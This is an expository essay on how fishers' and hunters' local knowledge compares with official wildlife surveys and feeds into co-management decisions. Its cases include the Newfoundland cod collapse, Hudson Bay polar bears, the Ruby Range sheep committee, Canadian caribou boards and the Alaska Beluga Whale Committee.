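Northern cod live off Labrador and north-eastern Newfoundland. They spawn offshore, and in summer many follow capelin, a small fish, towards the coast. Trawlers caught them offshore, while inshore fishers used traps, nets and lines from small boats. In 1977 Canada extended its fishing limits to 200 nautical miles and pushed out most foreign fleets. Government scientists expected the stock to rebuild.

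By contrast, inshore fishers reported during the 1980s that their catches were falling, the fish were getting smaller, and they had to set more gear to land the same amount. They blamed the trawlers for catching the cod before it could reach the coast. In 1986 their association commissioned a review from three biologists, Derek Keats, Donald Steele and John Green, who argued that the government was overestimating the stock.

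The official assessments used virtual population analysis, which estimates past fish numbers from catch records. Scientists take the number of fish of each age caught each year, assume that about 18 percent die of natural causes annually, and calculate how many must have been alive earlier. The method works well for generations that have already died out, but it gives little information about fish still in the sea, which are the ones managers need to know about. The scientists therefore adjusted their estimates for the most recent years to fit an annual autumn research trawl survey and the catch rates of commercial trawlers.

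The trawlers' catch rates were badly misleading. Cod gather in dense shoals, and a skipper with sonar can find them. Suppose 1,000 tonnes of cod are spread over 100 square kilometres, or 10 tonnes per square kilometre. If 800 tonnes disappear and the rest crowd into 20 square kilometres, the density is still 10 tonnes per square kilometre, and a trawler that finds the shoal will catch as much as before. Rose and Kulka (1999), in *Hyperaggregation of fish and fisheries*, found that catch rates in the northern cod fishery rose as the stock declined.

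Inshore fishers with traps fixed near the shore caught only the fish that came to them. Their catches were therefore a better sign that a stock was retreating from the edges of its range than the catches of boats that could follow the shoals. The scientists had a sensible reason for not using inshore catch rates to adjust their estimates, since a poor summer on the coast could simply mean that cold water had kept the cod offshore.

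The trawlers' catch rates were also fishers' data, from the fishers who were still catching plenty, so this was not a conflict between fishers' knowledge and scientific data. Each fleet was right about its own catches. The mistake was to treat one fleet's experience as a measure of the whole stock and explain away the other's.

In early 1989, new survey results and revised methods led the scientists to conclude that they had greatly overestimated the stock. They advised a 1989 catch of 125,000 tonnes, less than half of the 266,000 allowed in 1988, but the fisheries minister set the limit at 235,000. In 1990, a review panel led by Leslie Harris, the president of Newfoundland's Memorial University, criticised the scientists for placing too much confidence in a short and unreliable run of data. On 2 July 1992, John Crosbie, by then the fisheries minister, closed the fishery, expecting the closure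 to last two years. About 30,000 people lost their work, and the commercial fishery did not formally reopen until 2024.

Hutchings and Myers (1994), in *What can be learned from the collapse of a renewable resource?*, blame overfishing for the collapse. Other scientists give more weight to unusually cold water and a shortage of food. The inshore fishers' reports could not have settled that dispute, and falling coastal catches did not by themselves prove that the whole stock was shrinking. But the reports were a good reason to ask why two fleets fishing the same cod had such different experiences. Better knowledge would not have been enough, since even after the scientists changed their minds, the minister set the catch limit far above what they advised.

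### Polar bears in Western Hudson Bay

Sea ice in Hudson Bay melts every summer, and polar bears come ashore and eat little until the bay freezes again. Inuit in western coastal communities such as Arviat report seeing more bears than they used to, often close to houses and camps. Many conclude that the population is healthy or growing, but surveys mostly suggest that it is falling.

| Year | Method | Estimated bears | 95 percent range |
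|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Capture and recapture | 1,194 | 1,020 to 1,368 |
| 2004 | Capture and recapture | 935 | 794 to 1,076 |
| 2011 | Aerial survey | 1,030 | 754 to 1,406 |
| 2016 | Aerial survey | 842 | 562 to 1,121 |
| 2021 | Aerial survey | 618 | 385 to 852 |

In a capture study, researchers mark some bears, release them and later check what share of a new sample is marked. If they mark 200 bears and find that 20 of the next 100 are marked, the population is about 1,000. Real models also account for births, deaths and movement between samples. In an aerial survey, observers count bears along set flight lines and correct for those they probably missed.

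The method changed between the 2004 and 2011 estimates, so the apparent rise is not good evidence of growth. The capture teams had worked mainly around Churchill, Manitoba, and Inuit had complained that the teams were ignoring bears elsewhere. The aerial survey covered more of the coast and found bears outside the teams' area, which partly supported the complaint. The estimate then fell by 27 percent between 2016 and 2021, but the ranges for those two years overlap, so the aerial surveys alone leave some doubt about the decline.

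Regehr, Lunn and colleagues (2007), in *Effects of Earlier Sea Ice Breakup on Survival and Population Size of Polar Bears in Western Hudson Bay*, found that young and old bears survived less well when the ice broke up early. Stirling and Parkinson (2006), in *Possible Effects of Climate Warming on Selected Populations of Polar Bears in the Canadian Arctic*, explained the sightings by the change in the ice. Bears that come ashore earlier have had less time to feed on seals, so they run short of fat sooner and look for food around settlements.

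If that explanation is right, people can see more bears while the population shrinks. For example, if there are a quarter fewer bears but each one spends twice as long near a town, residents will see bears about 50 percent more often.

Inuit have offered other explanations for the gap. Some say that bears have lost their fear of people, or have moved to parts of the coast where the surveys detect fewer of them. A 2021 survey of the neighbouring Southern Hudson Bay population produced a higher estimate than the previous one. If bears had moved there from the western area, part of the western decline would be due to movement rather than deaths.

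The two sides may also be comparing the present with different periods. Elders remember the 1950s and 1960s, when heavy hunting had made bears scarce. The population recovered before the 1987 estimate. An elder who says there are more bears now than in his childhood may be right even if the population has fallen by half since the 1980s.

A decline in bear numbers since the 1980s looks more likely than growth, because the survival data and the repeated surveys both point to one. The sightings are misleading when used as a census, but they are good evidence that people meet bears more often, which a community needs to know when deciding how to keep its children safe.

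### Why experienced people misjudge numbers

Memory is one source of error. The biologist Daniel Pauly coined "shifting baseline syndrome" in *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries* (1995). Each generation takes the abundance it saw at the start of its career as normal and measures losses from there, so a long decline can pass without any one generation experiencing much of it. Pauly was writing about fisheries scientists, but the idea applies to fishers too.

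For *Rapidly shifting environmental baselines among fishers of the Gulf of California* (2005), Sáenz-Arroyo, Roberts and colleagues interviewed 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico. Old fishers named five times as many depleted species as young ones did, and four times as many depleted fishing sites. Some of the old fishers had caught 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best day as the young ones had on theirs. Few of the young fishers realised that large fish had once been common near the shore. Anyone who asks a community about change over time therefore needs to know how old the witnesses are and which years they are comparing. Long memories can also be the best available evidence. In the Ruby Range in Canada's Yukon, hunters could compare the wild sheep with a time before the biologists' surveys.

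Local knowledge can mislead when people can't observe the relevant facts from where they are. Four caribou herds calve on Alaska's North Slope. Their ranges overlap in autumn and winter, and hunters can't tell them apart in the field. The North Slope Borough Department of Wildlife Management reports that the Western Arctic herd fell from nearly 490,000 animals in 2003 to 121,000 in 2025, while the Teshekpuk herd was stable at its last count. From tracking data, the department estimates that 71 percent of the caribou taken by hunters in the village of Wainwright come from the declining herd. A hunter there could have a good season taking caribou from the other herds and reasonably doubt the decline.

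Witnesses also have a stake in the outcome. The government interviewed captains to learn how many whales their crews had struck and lost, and Tillman warns that some captains may have reported too few because they realised what the interviews were for. Inshore cod fishers wanted the government to restrict the trawlers, and a lower bear quota means less meat and income for Inuit hunters. A stake in the outcome doesn't make testimony false. The captains who correctly told scientists that their counts were missing whales had as strong an interest as anybody. But officials should ask witnesses for statements that a sceptic can check, such as that whales swim under the ice, because a claim like "we need a bigger quota" is hard to test.

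### Biases in official surveys

Official counts can also miss fish that residents know are there. Fyke nets, which funnel fish through a series of hoops into smaller and smaller nets, catch some species better than others. Scientists from Alaska's North Slope Borough ran fyke nets in a lagoon near Utqiaġvik for 561 hours in the summer of 2025 and caught nearly 5,000 fish, only two of them salmon. The borough's Department of Wildlife Management notes that residents regularly catch salmon there with gill nets, so someone who read only the survey would wrongly conclude that the lagoon had almost none.

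Conditions can also distort a survey that usually works. In 2019 closed leads in the sea ice kept the bowhead observers from counting early in the migration. Later the leads opened so wide that some whales passed too far away to see, and the lookout was unusually low. The resulting estimate of 14,025 whales was lower than the 2011 estimate, but the statisticians who produced it knew about these conditions and so did not believe that the population had fallen.

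The agencies that run surveys also have interests of their own. The US government chose not to object to the 1977 ban because it feared losing influence over whale conservation elsewhere. To enforce the ban, it preferred a law that required no formal hearing, which was quicker but risked shutting the Iñupiat out of the decision. The borough now runs the bowhead census and says openly that maintaining the whaling quota is one of its main goals. An outsider could reasonably question a count run by people who benefit from a high number.

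However, the IWC's scientific committee reviews every estimate, including the borough's, before using it to set limits. In 2019 NOAA also surveyed the whales from the air, using a different method in a different season, and estimated that there were 17,175. The borough's estimate was lower, at 14,025, but the margins of error overlapped.

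## Why can shared knowledge still fail to affect decisions?

Local knowledge can reach the right committee in a form everyone there understands and still change nothing, because officials often cannot defend a decision that rests on it alone. One of the most detailed accounts of this comes from the Ruby Range in Canada's Yukon territory, where a committee took up a disagreement between hunters and biologists about wild sheep. In *Reevaluating the Co-Management Success Story*, the anthropologist Paul Nadasdy (2003) calls the committee a "dismal failure" in many ways, though several biologists who sat on it thought it a model for others to copy.

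### The Ruby Range committee

Dall sheep are white mountain sheep, and trophy hunters prize the rams for their curling horns. In November 1995 the Kluane First Nation, an Indigenous people of the south-west Yukon, called a meeting because its members were worried about falling sheep numbers. Participants set up the Ruby Range Sheep Steering Committee, with members from First Nations, the territorial and federal governments, two environmental groups and the local outfitters, who guide paying hunters. The committee could only make recommendations to a territory-wide wildlife board, which advised a minister. *The Anti-politics of TEK* explains that the minister was only required to reply in writing.

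Everyone agreed that there were fewer sheep. The biologists and outfitters thought the decline was fairly small. They attributed it to several years of bad weather and thought wolves, coyotes, low-flying aircraft and off-road vehicles might have made it worse. They expected the sheep to recover and opposed any limit on hunting. The Kluane members said that numbers had been falling since the 1960s and had reached a crisis. They blamed hunting, above all by the outfitters, and wanted a ban or at least a quota. Some elders found the weather theory disrespectful to the sheep because it implied that the animals were too stupid to look after themselves in their own country.

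A ban on sheep hunting would have cost the outfitters business and the government licence and trophy fees. The Yukon had only 20 outfitters, but they were well organised, and at least two members of the territorial legislature in 1995, including the government leader, were former outfitters. For Kluane people, sheep were food and part of who they were. One man had risked prison to get sheep meat for his father's funeral feast. Kluane people said they had already stopped hunting in the Ruby Range for several years out of concern for the animals. A biologist who called for a ban without scientific evidence could lose his reputation and possibly his job.

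### What the numbers left out

The committee spent much of its time turning its members' knowledge into numbers, written text and lines on maps, and a good deal of what the elders knew was lost in the process. The clearest example concerns the "full curl" rule, which lets most hunters shoot a ram only when its horns have grown through a complete circle, usually around its ninth year. Kluane members objected that old rams teach the younger ones how to mate and survive. One compared shooting them to killing off all the elders in a village.

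The biologists searched the scientific literature and found no evidence against the rule, and the committee never seriously considered replacing it with a quota. In effect, the committee treated a lack of research as evidence that the rule did no harm. But the Kluane people were arguing, as the biologists did when they called for sparing ewes, that losing one animal can reduce the population by far more than one. A biologist can estimate how many lambs a dead ewe would have borne, but nobody had a figure for what an old ram teaches. *The Anti-politics of TEK* points out that some scientists make very similar claims about elephants, so the idea was not unscientific.

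Even simple sheep counts lost context when they were presented without the hunters' routes. Every hunter covers a different set of valleys over the year, so two honest hunters should report different numbers. Without the routes, these differences can make the testimony look unreliable. Some biologists interpreted them that way, and one told Nadasdy that traditional knowledge was "too fluid and dependent upon individuals" to combine with science.

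### A target of 1,314 sheep

The translation preserved one important claim. Every hunter who spoke to the committee said there had once been many more sheep and that the decline began well before the government started counting them. The Yukon hired its first wildlife biologist in 1974 and surveyed the Ruby Range regularly only from 1979, while some elders remembered the 1920s.

After long debate, the committee set its population target at the 1980 level of 1,314 sheep, the highest that any aerial survey had recorded. The elders said that the decline was already well under way by 1980, but the biologists would not go higher because they had no independent way to check that there had ever been more sheep. The Kluane members settled for 1,314 because it was the most they could get, so the target came entirely from the survey record. The bowhead captains' knowledge could be checked because the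 whales were still there to be recorded by hydrophone, but no new survey could count the sheep of 1960.

The biologists' own figures partly supported the elders. In 1997 the committee treated 12 sheep as 2 percent of the population, which implies a total of about 600. If that figure covers the same area as the 1980 survey, the population had more than halved in 17 years, which is more than a minor dip. But the evidence on the cause weighs against the elders' view. The biologists told the committee that almost all of Alaska's sheep populations had fallen by 40 to 70 percent, even where people hunted little or not at all. The elders may well have been right about the size of the decline but wrong about how much of it the outfitters caused.

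The same demand for verification limited which areas the committee could consider. Douglas Dickson, a Kluane hunter and guide, described counting 600 sheep from a mountain near the White River in 1953. He could still count 600 there twenty years later, but by the time of the committee, hunters struggled to find any. The biologists had flown only two large surveys of that area, in 1974 and 1993, and they refused to include it. The committee confined itself to the part of the Ruby Range that the government already surveyed, a small fraction of the country the elders were worried about.

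### The 147 missing sheep

Biologists did once change their minds because of what someone else on the committee knew. In July 1996 their helicopter survey found 147 fewer sheep than the year before, a drop of almost 26 percent. They had reasons to distrust the result, because they normally flew in June and because there was still snow on the mountains that year, which makes white sheep hard to see.

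That autumn an outfitter had eight guides count sheep in his hunting area. Their results closely matched the helicopter survey except in one subzone, where they found about 100 sheep and the survey had found none. The outfitter and the biologists met, compared figures, and concluded that those 100 animals had been outside the study area in July and had returned by the hunting season. They attributed the rest of the drop to the snow and the survey date. When the biologists presented the survey to the full committee in January 1997, they were confident that the sheep had not declined that year.

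Nadasdy argues that power explains why this count succeeded where the elders' testimony failed. The outfitter had an obvious motive to exaggerate, since a healthy population meant no limits on his business. The biologists took his figure at face value, though they had refused to act on the word of some of the most respected people in the Kluane community. They also settled the question with him privately, so the Kluane members could not challenge his numbers. Nadasdy finds it almost inconceivable that First Nation members could have explained away such a drop at a meeting without the biologists. He writes that this incident, more than any other, destroyed Kluane people's confidence in the process.

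A simpler explanation is that biologists could check the guides' count but not the elders' history. The guides had counted the same population within weeks of the survey, and this outfitter, unlike the others, recorded his sheep by the same subzones as the government. His numbers closely matched the government's in all the other subzones, which was a good reason to believe him about the one that differed. The elders were describing a population from decades earlier, and there was nothing to compare their accounts with. A biologist with no interest in pleasing outfitters could have accepted the guides' count and hesitated over the elders' history.

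This one incident is not enough to distinguish between these explanations, because the committee had neither a recent First Nation count by subzone nor an outfitter's uncorroborated memories of the 1960s. Comparability seems enough to explain why the biologists believed the guides. It explains less well why they would not support even a quota while the size of the past population remained in doubt. Nadasdy's argument explains this refusal better. He thinks that some biologists may have believed the elders, but that belief was not enough because the biologists knew the government could not have restricted the outfitters without overwhelming proof. The elders needed far better evidence than the outfitter did because accepting their account would have meant drastic action against an influential industry, while accepting his count required no action.

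The rule that only independently verifiable testimony counts has a sound purpose. Everyone on the committee had something to gain, and without such a rule the committee might have believed whoever had the best connections. But the government had decided where and when to survey, so it had also largely decided which testimony anyone could verify. A fairer rule would also have required evidence for inaction, by asking the outfitters to show that the hunting was safe.

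The Kluane members were not neutral judges of the evidence either. They dismissed the biologists as newcomers who glimpsed the sheep from a helicopter once a year, and they said the June lamb counts were misleading because so many lambs died soon after. In a review of *Hunters and Bureaucrats*, Nadasdy's book about the case, Bierwert (2004) concludes from Nadasdy's account that both sides had trouble seeing the other's point of view, but that the biologists controlled the process.

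### Success for whom?

The committee finished with 24 recommendations. Eighteen concerned matters such as predators, education, aircraft and future research, on which its members largely agreed. One concerned traditional knowledge, but its wording was so weak that First Nation members thought it useless. The other five relied on voluntary limits on hunting. Outfitters would limit themselves to 2 percent of the sheep population, other Yukon residents would stop hunting sheep in the area, and First Nation hunters would not resume. This apparent compromise therefore left the entire permitted harvest to the outfitters.

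One outfitter who had promised to take no more than 12 sheep killed 17 in the 1997 season. By the spring of 1998, only one of the committee's recommendations had led to any action. This was a restriction on off-road vehicles in part of the range, which was already under discussion before the committee existed.

Most of the biologists and officials were nevertheless enthusiastic. They had never expected the minister to limit hunting, and one told Nadasdy that he saw the committee mainly as a way to reduce hostility between the outfitters and the Kluane First Nation. By that standard it had done well, since people who distrusted one another had talked civilly for almost three years and agreed on recommendations by consensus. Kluane people, who had asked for help with the sheep, judged the committee by what happened to them, and most called it an utter failure.

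A case study based on interviews with the officials would have recorded a success, and it would have reported their views accurately. Nadasdy wrote in 2003 that he had yet to find a published account of failed co-management in the North, although at conferences he had often heard Indigenous participants complain over coffee about projects that government managers had just praised from the podium. Readers of a published success story should therefore check who judged it a success, and whether they meant that people got on better or that a decision changed. Published criticism also needs to be read with care. *Co-management and Indigenous Communities* (2005) describes the earlier literature as sharply polarised between enchantment and disenchantment, with more of both than of careful analysis. Nadasdy does not claim that the Ruby Range is typical.

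### The caribou board

The Beverly and Qamanirjuaq Caribou Management Board is a better test of how typical the Ruby Range case is, because the board has lasted since 1982 and several researchers have studied it. Eight of its 13 members represent Indigenous communities, but like the Ruby Range committee, it can only advise. It exists because governments rejected a proposal from Dene and Métis hunters for a board made up only of users.

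Hunters disputed the falling counts that led to the board's creation. They said that the caribou had moved further north and that the biologists had missed most of them. Kendrick (2000), in *Community Perceptions of the Beverly-Qamanirjuaq Caribou Management Board*, reports that when biologists began counting from aerial photographs, they found that observers in the earlier surveys had recorded only half as many animals as the photographs showed. These results were released in 1984. The hunters were right that the counts were too low, whether or not they were right about the reason.

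Although the community members were right, they didn't get much of a hearing at the board's meetings. Spak's *The Position of Indigenous Knowledge in Canadian Co-management Organizations* draws on 18 months of fieldwork in three Dene communities between 1996 and 1998. Spak estimates that government members spoke for about 80 percent of the time at all four board meetings she attended in those years. They used abbreviations and technical terms without explaining them, and some community members asked her in private what the words meant. Attendance by community representatives dropped as the meetings went on.

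Elders came to the community meetings to object to putting satellite collars on caribou. In Dene teaching, a caribou that lets itself be caught is offering itself as food, and collaring and releasing it refuses the gift, so the animals may stop offering themselves. Officials either politely ignored the objection or replied that the collars were small and light, which didn't address it. In 1997 a consultant proposed a community-led study of traditional knowledge. The government members, one of whom said "We just want to collect information for our purpose," wanted something quick to fill the gaps in their database.

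Kendrick views the board more favourably, though she acknowledges a scholarship from it. She interviewed people in two caribou-hunting communities in 1993 and 1994 and studied the board's minutes. Governments had adopted almost all of the board's recommendations in its first ten years. Their adoption is weaker evidence of the hunters' influence than it seems, because officials did most of the talking at meetings and then advised the governments that received the recommendations.

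Forest fires provide a better example of shared knowledge affecting decisions. Hunters wanted fire crews to protect the old forest where caribou feed in winter and the unburned corridors through which they migrate. Government members of the advisory board thought they knew too little about how fire affected caribou. One hunter called that ludicrous, given how much the users knew, and the hunters persuaded the board to map the areas that mattered instead of paying for more research. The government of the Northwest Territories, which had previously spent money only on protecting saleable timber, eventually changed which fires it fought. This took more than a decade, and Saskatchewan and Manitoba never paid for anything similar. Still, the hunters had changed public spending by answering a question they chose themselves. Shared knowledge can therefore affect decisions even through an advisory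 board, at least when it can be mapped and doesn't threaten anyone's business.

In a survey Kendrick cites, 87 percent of managers thought the board had given caribou users more sense of control over their lives, but only 27 percent of users agreed. Managers and users had differed in much the same way over the Ruby Range.

That survey belonged to a project that compared the board with Alaska's management of its Western Arctic caribou herd. Alaska takes advice from local hunters' committees but reserves no seats for them on the state board that sets the rules. For *Contrasts in Use and Perceptions of Biological Data for Caribou Management*, Klein, Moorehead and colleagues (1999) interviewed 48 government managers and about 200 hunters in each region. Alaskan hunters were more willing than Canadian ones to accept collars, aerial surveys and, if necessary, restrictive quotas, although the researchers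 had expected more direct involvement to make hunters value biological data more. The Geophysical Institute at the University of Alaska Fairbanks reports that the researchers were surprised to find Alaska's system working a bit better.

Seats on a board are evidently not enough, but the comparison doesn't show that they do harm, because the Canadian herds range over more than twice as much land, under several governments, and some of the hunters had far worse memories of wildlife officials. In the late 1950s the Canadian government moved the Dene who now live at Tadoule Lake to the town of Churchill. Older members of the community told Kendrick that biologists had helped justify the move by accusing the Dene of killing too many caribou. About 300 people were moved, and 117 of them died before the community returned to its own land in the early 1970s.

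Neither system had faced a hard decision either. Klein and Kruse note in *Assessing effectiveness of caribou management systems* that the herds had been large throughout the period, so nobody had needed to recommend a quota. The Ruby Range committee broke down over a quota recommendation.

Spak also observed the Gwich'in Renewable Resource Board, which was created under a land claim agreement. It employs its own biologists, whereas those who advise the caribou board work for government departments. At one meeting, she heard a fish biologist and an elder use Gwich'in place names as they discussed where and how to run a survey. The Gwich'in board still put satellite transmitters on animals, and its biologists still decided what counted as useful knowledge. But because they worked for the board, listening to elders was part of their job.

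## Which co-management arrangements work?

Co-managed fisheries tend to do best when they have respected local leaders, fishers who trust one another, and secure rights that make it worth leaving fish in the water. Most of the evidence comes from comparisons of published cases, which can show that these conditions accompany success but can't reliably show that they cause it.

Success also has more than one meaning. An arrangement may help the fish, help the people who depend on them, or bring those people's knowledge into decisions. Officials praised the Ruby Range committee for calming a dispute, for example, although it did almost nothing for the sheep. Researchers have measured catches far more often than they have asked whether anyone used fishers' knowledge.

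### A comparison of 130 fisheries

In 2011 the fisheries scientists Nicolas Gutiérrez, Ray Hilborn and Omar Defeo published a comparison of 130 co-managed fisheries in 44 countries, using data from scientific papers, government and other reports, and interviews. They scored each fishery on eight outcomes, including community empowerment, sustainable catches, more abundant fish and better prices. The University of Washington, where Gutiérrez was a doctoral student, gives the distribution of scores.

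| Positive outcomes, out of eight | Share of the 130 fisheries |
|---|---|
| 6 to 8 | 40% |
| 4 or 5 | 25% |
| 2 or 3 | 18% |
| 0 or 1 | 17% |

About two-thirds of the fisheries therefore achieved at least half of the outcomes, while about one in six achieved one or none.

The researchers also looked for features of the fisheries that were associated with high scores. Strong community leadership had the strongest association, followed by catch quotas for individuals or communities, social cohesion, and protected areas. Enforcement, long-term policies and the biology of the species mattered less. Fisheries with at least eight of the features did best. The researchers attribute this to redundancy, meaning that one measure can make up for the failure of another. For instance, if fishers exceed their quota, a closed area still protects some of the breeding stock.

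These results fit the work of Elinor Ostrom, who won the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for showing that people who share a resource can often manage it themselves, without a central authority or private owners. But every fishery in the study was co-managed, so it can't show that co-management works better than a government acting alone, or than leaving fishers to their own customs.

The literature may also overstate how often co-management works, because researchers may be more likely to write about successes than failures. Suppose that 1,000 co-managed fisheries exist and half of them succeed. If researchers write about 20 percent of the successes but only 5 percent of the failures, the literature will contain 100 successes and 25 failures, and co-management will seem to work 80 percent of the time. Nobody knows the real rates, but Nadasdy had difficulty finding any published account of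 failed co-management in the North, which suggests that the bias exists.

Another weakness of the finding about leadership is that success can also produce leaders. When a fishery recovers, its members have good reason to trust one another and credit whoever was in charge, while someone interviewed about a failed fishery is more likely to remember the quarrels. The researchers had no controlled comparison that could separate these effects, such as one between similar villages that received help developing leaders at different times.

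Finally, adding up eight outcomes hides which ones a fishery achieved, much as averaging the radiologists' answers hid their disagreement. A fishery could score six out of eight while its fish were becoming scarcer. Of the eight, community empowerment comes closest to measuring the influence of fishers' knowledge, but people can gain power over a fishery without anyone asking what they know about fish.

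### Secure rights in Chile

The link between secure rights and success is easier to believe because the mechanism is fairly clear. The loco, a large sea snail also called the Chilean abalone, is Chile's most valuable shellfish. Until the late 1980s anyone could collect it, so divers had little reason to leave small snails to grow when another diver could take them.

In 1988 fishers, scientists and the government agreed that only local fishers could take loco, a sea snail, along four kilometres of Chile's coast. The fishers set and enforced simple rules. In a piece published by the University of Washington, Gutiérrez writes that they came to think of the area as a savings account. Within about two decades Chile had more than 700 such areas, involving over 20,000 fishers.

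That growth shows that the idea appealed to fishers and officials, but not that all 700 areas have healthy stocks. *The importance of interplay between leadership and social capital in shaping outcomes* (2017) compares six of the areas on several social and ecological outcomes. Social capital means trust, shared norms and useful connections. The comparison suggests that it helps to consider these separately, because leadership interacts with particular parts of social capital to affect results. A village whose fishers trust one another but know nobody in government may need a different sort of leader from a village with good contacts and constant feuds. A government that wants to copy the Chilean model can't simply mandate more social cohesion, and six cases are too few to settle which combinations of leadership and social capital work.

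Chile's reform is also weak evidence about the value of local knowledge, because exclusive rights would encourage restraint even if scientists set every catch limit. However, people who expect to fish the same cove for decades have more reason to watch it closely.

### How often does fishers' knowledge lead to action?

*From fisher's perceptions to fisheries governance* (2026) reviews 102 peer-reviewed studies published between 1999 and 2025 and looks more directly at whether anyone acts on what fishers know. *The Missing Link Between Local Knowledge and Fisheries Management* summarises the results. In 85 percent of the studies, fishers' knowledge revealed at least one sign of overexploitation, such as smaller fish, lost habitat, or lower catches for the same effort. Fishers' memories went back 50 to 80 years further than official monitoring.

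But this knowledge informed a formally implemented management measure in only 8 percent of the studies, or about eight cases. Five of those reported a measurable ecological improvement.

The reviewers conclude that closing the gap between local knowledge and management decisions requires "institutional reform, not improved knowledge generation." They compared cases from the Solomon Islands, Fiji, Guyana, Egypt and Canada, and found that local knowledge entered management where the community had recognised rights to the resource, in law or by custom, and the decision process obliged managers to respond. The Ruby Range committee lacked the second condition in any useful form, since the minister could satisfy the rules by writing a letter.

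The percentages can't support so firm a conclusion. The 85 percent figure doesn't measure how often fishers are right, because researchers who interview fishers about decline usually go where they already suspect one, and a report of smaller fish counts as a sign of decline whether or not other data confirm it. To judge accuracy, a reader would also need to know how often fishers report a decline in a healthy stock. The reviewers note that habitat damage or a changing climate can produce the same signs, and they recommend checking against independent data where possible. Such checks would improve the knowledge, and the dispute over Hudson Bay's polar bears shows why that matters. The form of the knowledge may also be an obstacle. The marine scientist Benjamin Jones and colleagues (2024) reviewed 397 articles on Indigenous and local knowledge in fisheries and argue that its structural differences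 from quantitative data have stalled its use in management.

The 8 percent figure has a different weakness because it counts studies instead of fisheries or proposals. Many researchers never set out to change a rule. A study that reconstructs the size of fish in the 1950s can succeed without leading to any regulation. An agency may also act years after the paper appears. An official who listens to fishers every week may never publish anything about it, and the 2026 review covered only peer-reviewed work in English. The rate at which agencies use fishers' knowledge could therefore be well above or below 8 percent.

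Five of the eight cases showed improvement, but eight cases are too few for a reliable success rate. Even if they were a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from roughly 25 to 90 percent. They probably aren't random, because successful measures make more attractive papers. The review is most persuasive in showing that researchers have often documented what fishers know but seldom a decision that followed from it.

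### Rights on paper and in practice

Many governments have adopted co-management in law. The broadest attempt to compare those laws with practice is *Illuminating Hidden Harvests* (2023), a study of small-scale fisheries by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), Duke University and WorldFish. Small-scale fishers mostly work near shore or on inland waters with simple gear, and they land at least 40 percent of the world's catch. Gutiérrez was one of the lead researchers, so the study is not entirely independent of the 130-fishery comparison.

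At the national level, 40 percent of the small-scale catch the researchers examined came from fisheries with formal provisions for co-management. Country experts thought fishers participated to a high degree in only half of these, or about 20 percent of the catch. At the local level, formal provisions covered 90 percent of the catch, but the experts saw high participation in only 40 percent.

These figures cover 55 percent of the estimated global small-scale catch, so they may not hold for the rest. They also depend on experts' impressions of participation, which can differ from influence. A caribou board meeting where community members held most of the seats might have looked highly participatory to anyone who didn't notice that officials did most of the talking. If experts often make that mistake, the gap between law and practice is wider than the study found.

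In a related paper, *Illuminating the multidimensional contributions of small-scale fisheries*, Basurto, Gutierrez and colleagues (2025) analysed the fisheries policies of 51 countries to see which rights fishers hold. They distinguished the right to help decide how, when and where people fish from the rights to exclude outsiders and to transfer access to someone else.

| Formal rights of fishers | Share of small-scale catch |
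|---|---|
| None | 63.8% |
| Management only | 12.9% |
| Management, plus either exclusion or transfer | 20.9% |
| Management, exclusion and transfer | 1.7% |

In Chile, fishers had reason to limit their fishing because they could exclude others. By this count, fishers formally have both that kind of right and a say in management for less than a quarter of the catch. Basurto and colleagues warn against treating the remaining fisheries as unmanaged, because customary rules may govern fishing where written law does not. Such rules may work very well, but they give fishers little protection if a port developer or an industrial fleet arrives.

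Scale limits what fishers can do with the rights they have. FAO, Duke University and WorldFish report that most policies granting management rights apply only to small areas, and that fishers usually lack a clear way to take part in national decisions. Newfoundland's inshore fishers could have lost their cod to offshore trawlers even if they had managed their own coves perfectly. Commenting on the 130-fishery comparison, the marine ecologist Boris Worm similarly worried that illegal or foreign fishing and a changing climate could undo a local success.

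### The Alaska Beluga Whale Committee

Large surveys reveal little about what hunters and scientists do differently when co-management goes well. *Integration or co-optation?* (2007), a study of the Alaska Beluga Whale Committee, notes that little research had examined successful efforts to combine traditional knowledge with science. Belugas are small white whales that Alaska Native villages hunt for food. Hunters, officials and scientists founded the committee in 1988, partly because the 1977 ban on bowhead hunting had shown what could happen if outsiders took control.

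*Alaska Beluga Whale Committee* (Frost, Gray and colleagues, 2021) describes how the committee works. It was written by some of the committee's members, so it is hardly neutral, and it isn't a formal evaluation. But many of the features it describes are matters of record, and several differ sharply from those of the caribou board and the Ruby Range committee.

Hunters, government scientists and managers are all full members with votes, except that only hunters may vote on hunting. Most similar Alaskan groups give votes only to Alaska Natives and treat scientists as outside advisers. When federal officials worried that voting might look like a conflict of interest, Tom Gray, the chairman, argued that they should be "at the table making decisions, not on the sidelines." This gives officials some responsibility for the outcome without letting them outvote hunters on the hunt. Hunters are also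 the majority, with 28 village delegates attending in 2019.

Committee members tend to stay for a long time. Six of the eight agency representatives and scientists had served for at least ten years, as had 40 percent of the regional and community delegates. The committee has repeatedly decided against hiring an executive director, so members organise meetings and plan research themselves. This limits what they can get done, but hunters and scientists deal with each other outside formal sessions and have years to learn whose word is reliable. The two groups also catch whales together. In Bristol Bay, they developed their methods jointly, using the hunters' knowledge of the mud bars, the extreme tides and how best to approach a beluga.

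The most important difference may be that hunters help decide what to study. At a 1989 meeting, someone proposed using genetics, then a new technique for this purpose, to find out whether Alaska's belugas belonged to separate stocks. The committee had no money for it, so hunters suggested using travel funds left over because bad weather had kept some members at home. Hunters have since supplied more than 2,000 skin samples and are using the results to write management plans for particular stocks.

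This let hunters test their own claims. They had proposed that the spring and autumn belugas in Norton Sound might come from different stocks, because the animals differed in size and behaviour. The genetic evidence partly supported this idea. Scientists now treat the local belugas as one stock, but in some years whales from other stocks arrive in autumn. Unlike the Kluane elders, beluga hunters could collect evidence that scientists would accept.

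Hunters applied other knowledge directly, without anyone writing it down. Scientists had failed several times to put satellite tags on belugas in the eastern Bering Sea because the whales were unpredictable, the weather was bad, and visiting researchers had little time. A local hunter can wait for good conditions and recognize them. In 2012 a hunter whom the committee had trained netted and tagged a beluga near Nome, and the five tags he had placed by 2021 supplied the only tracking data for that stock. The committee trained hunters in tagging only with their communities' consent, whereas officials on the caribou board had dismissed Dene objections to collars.

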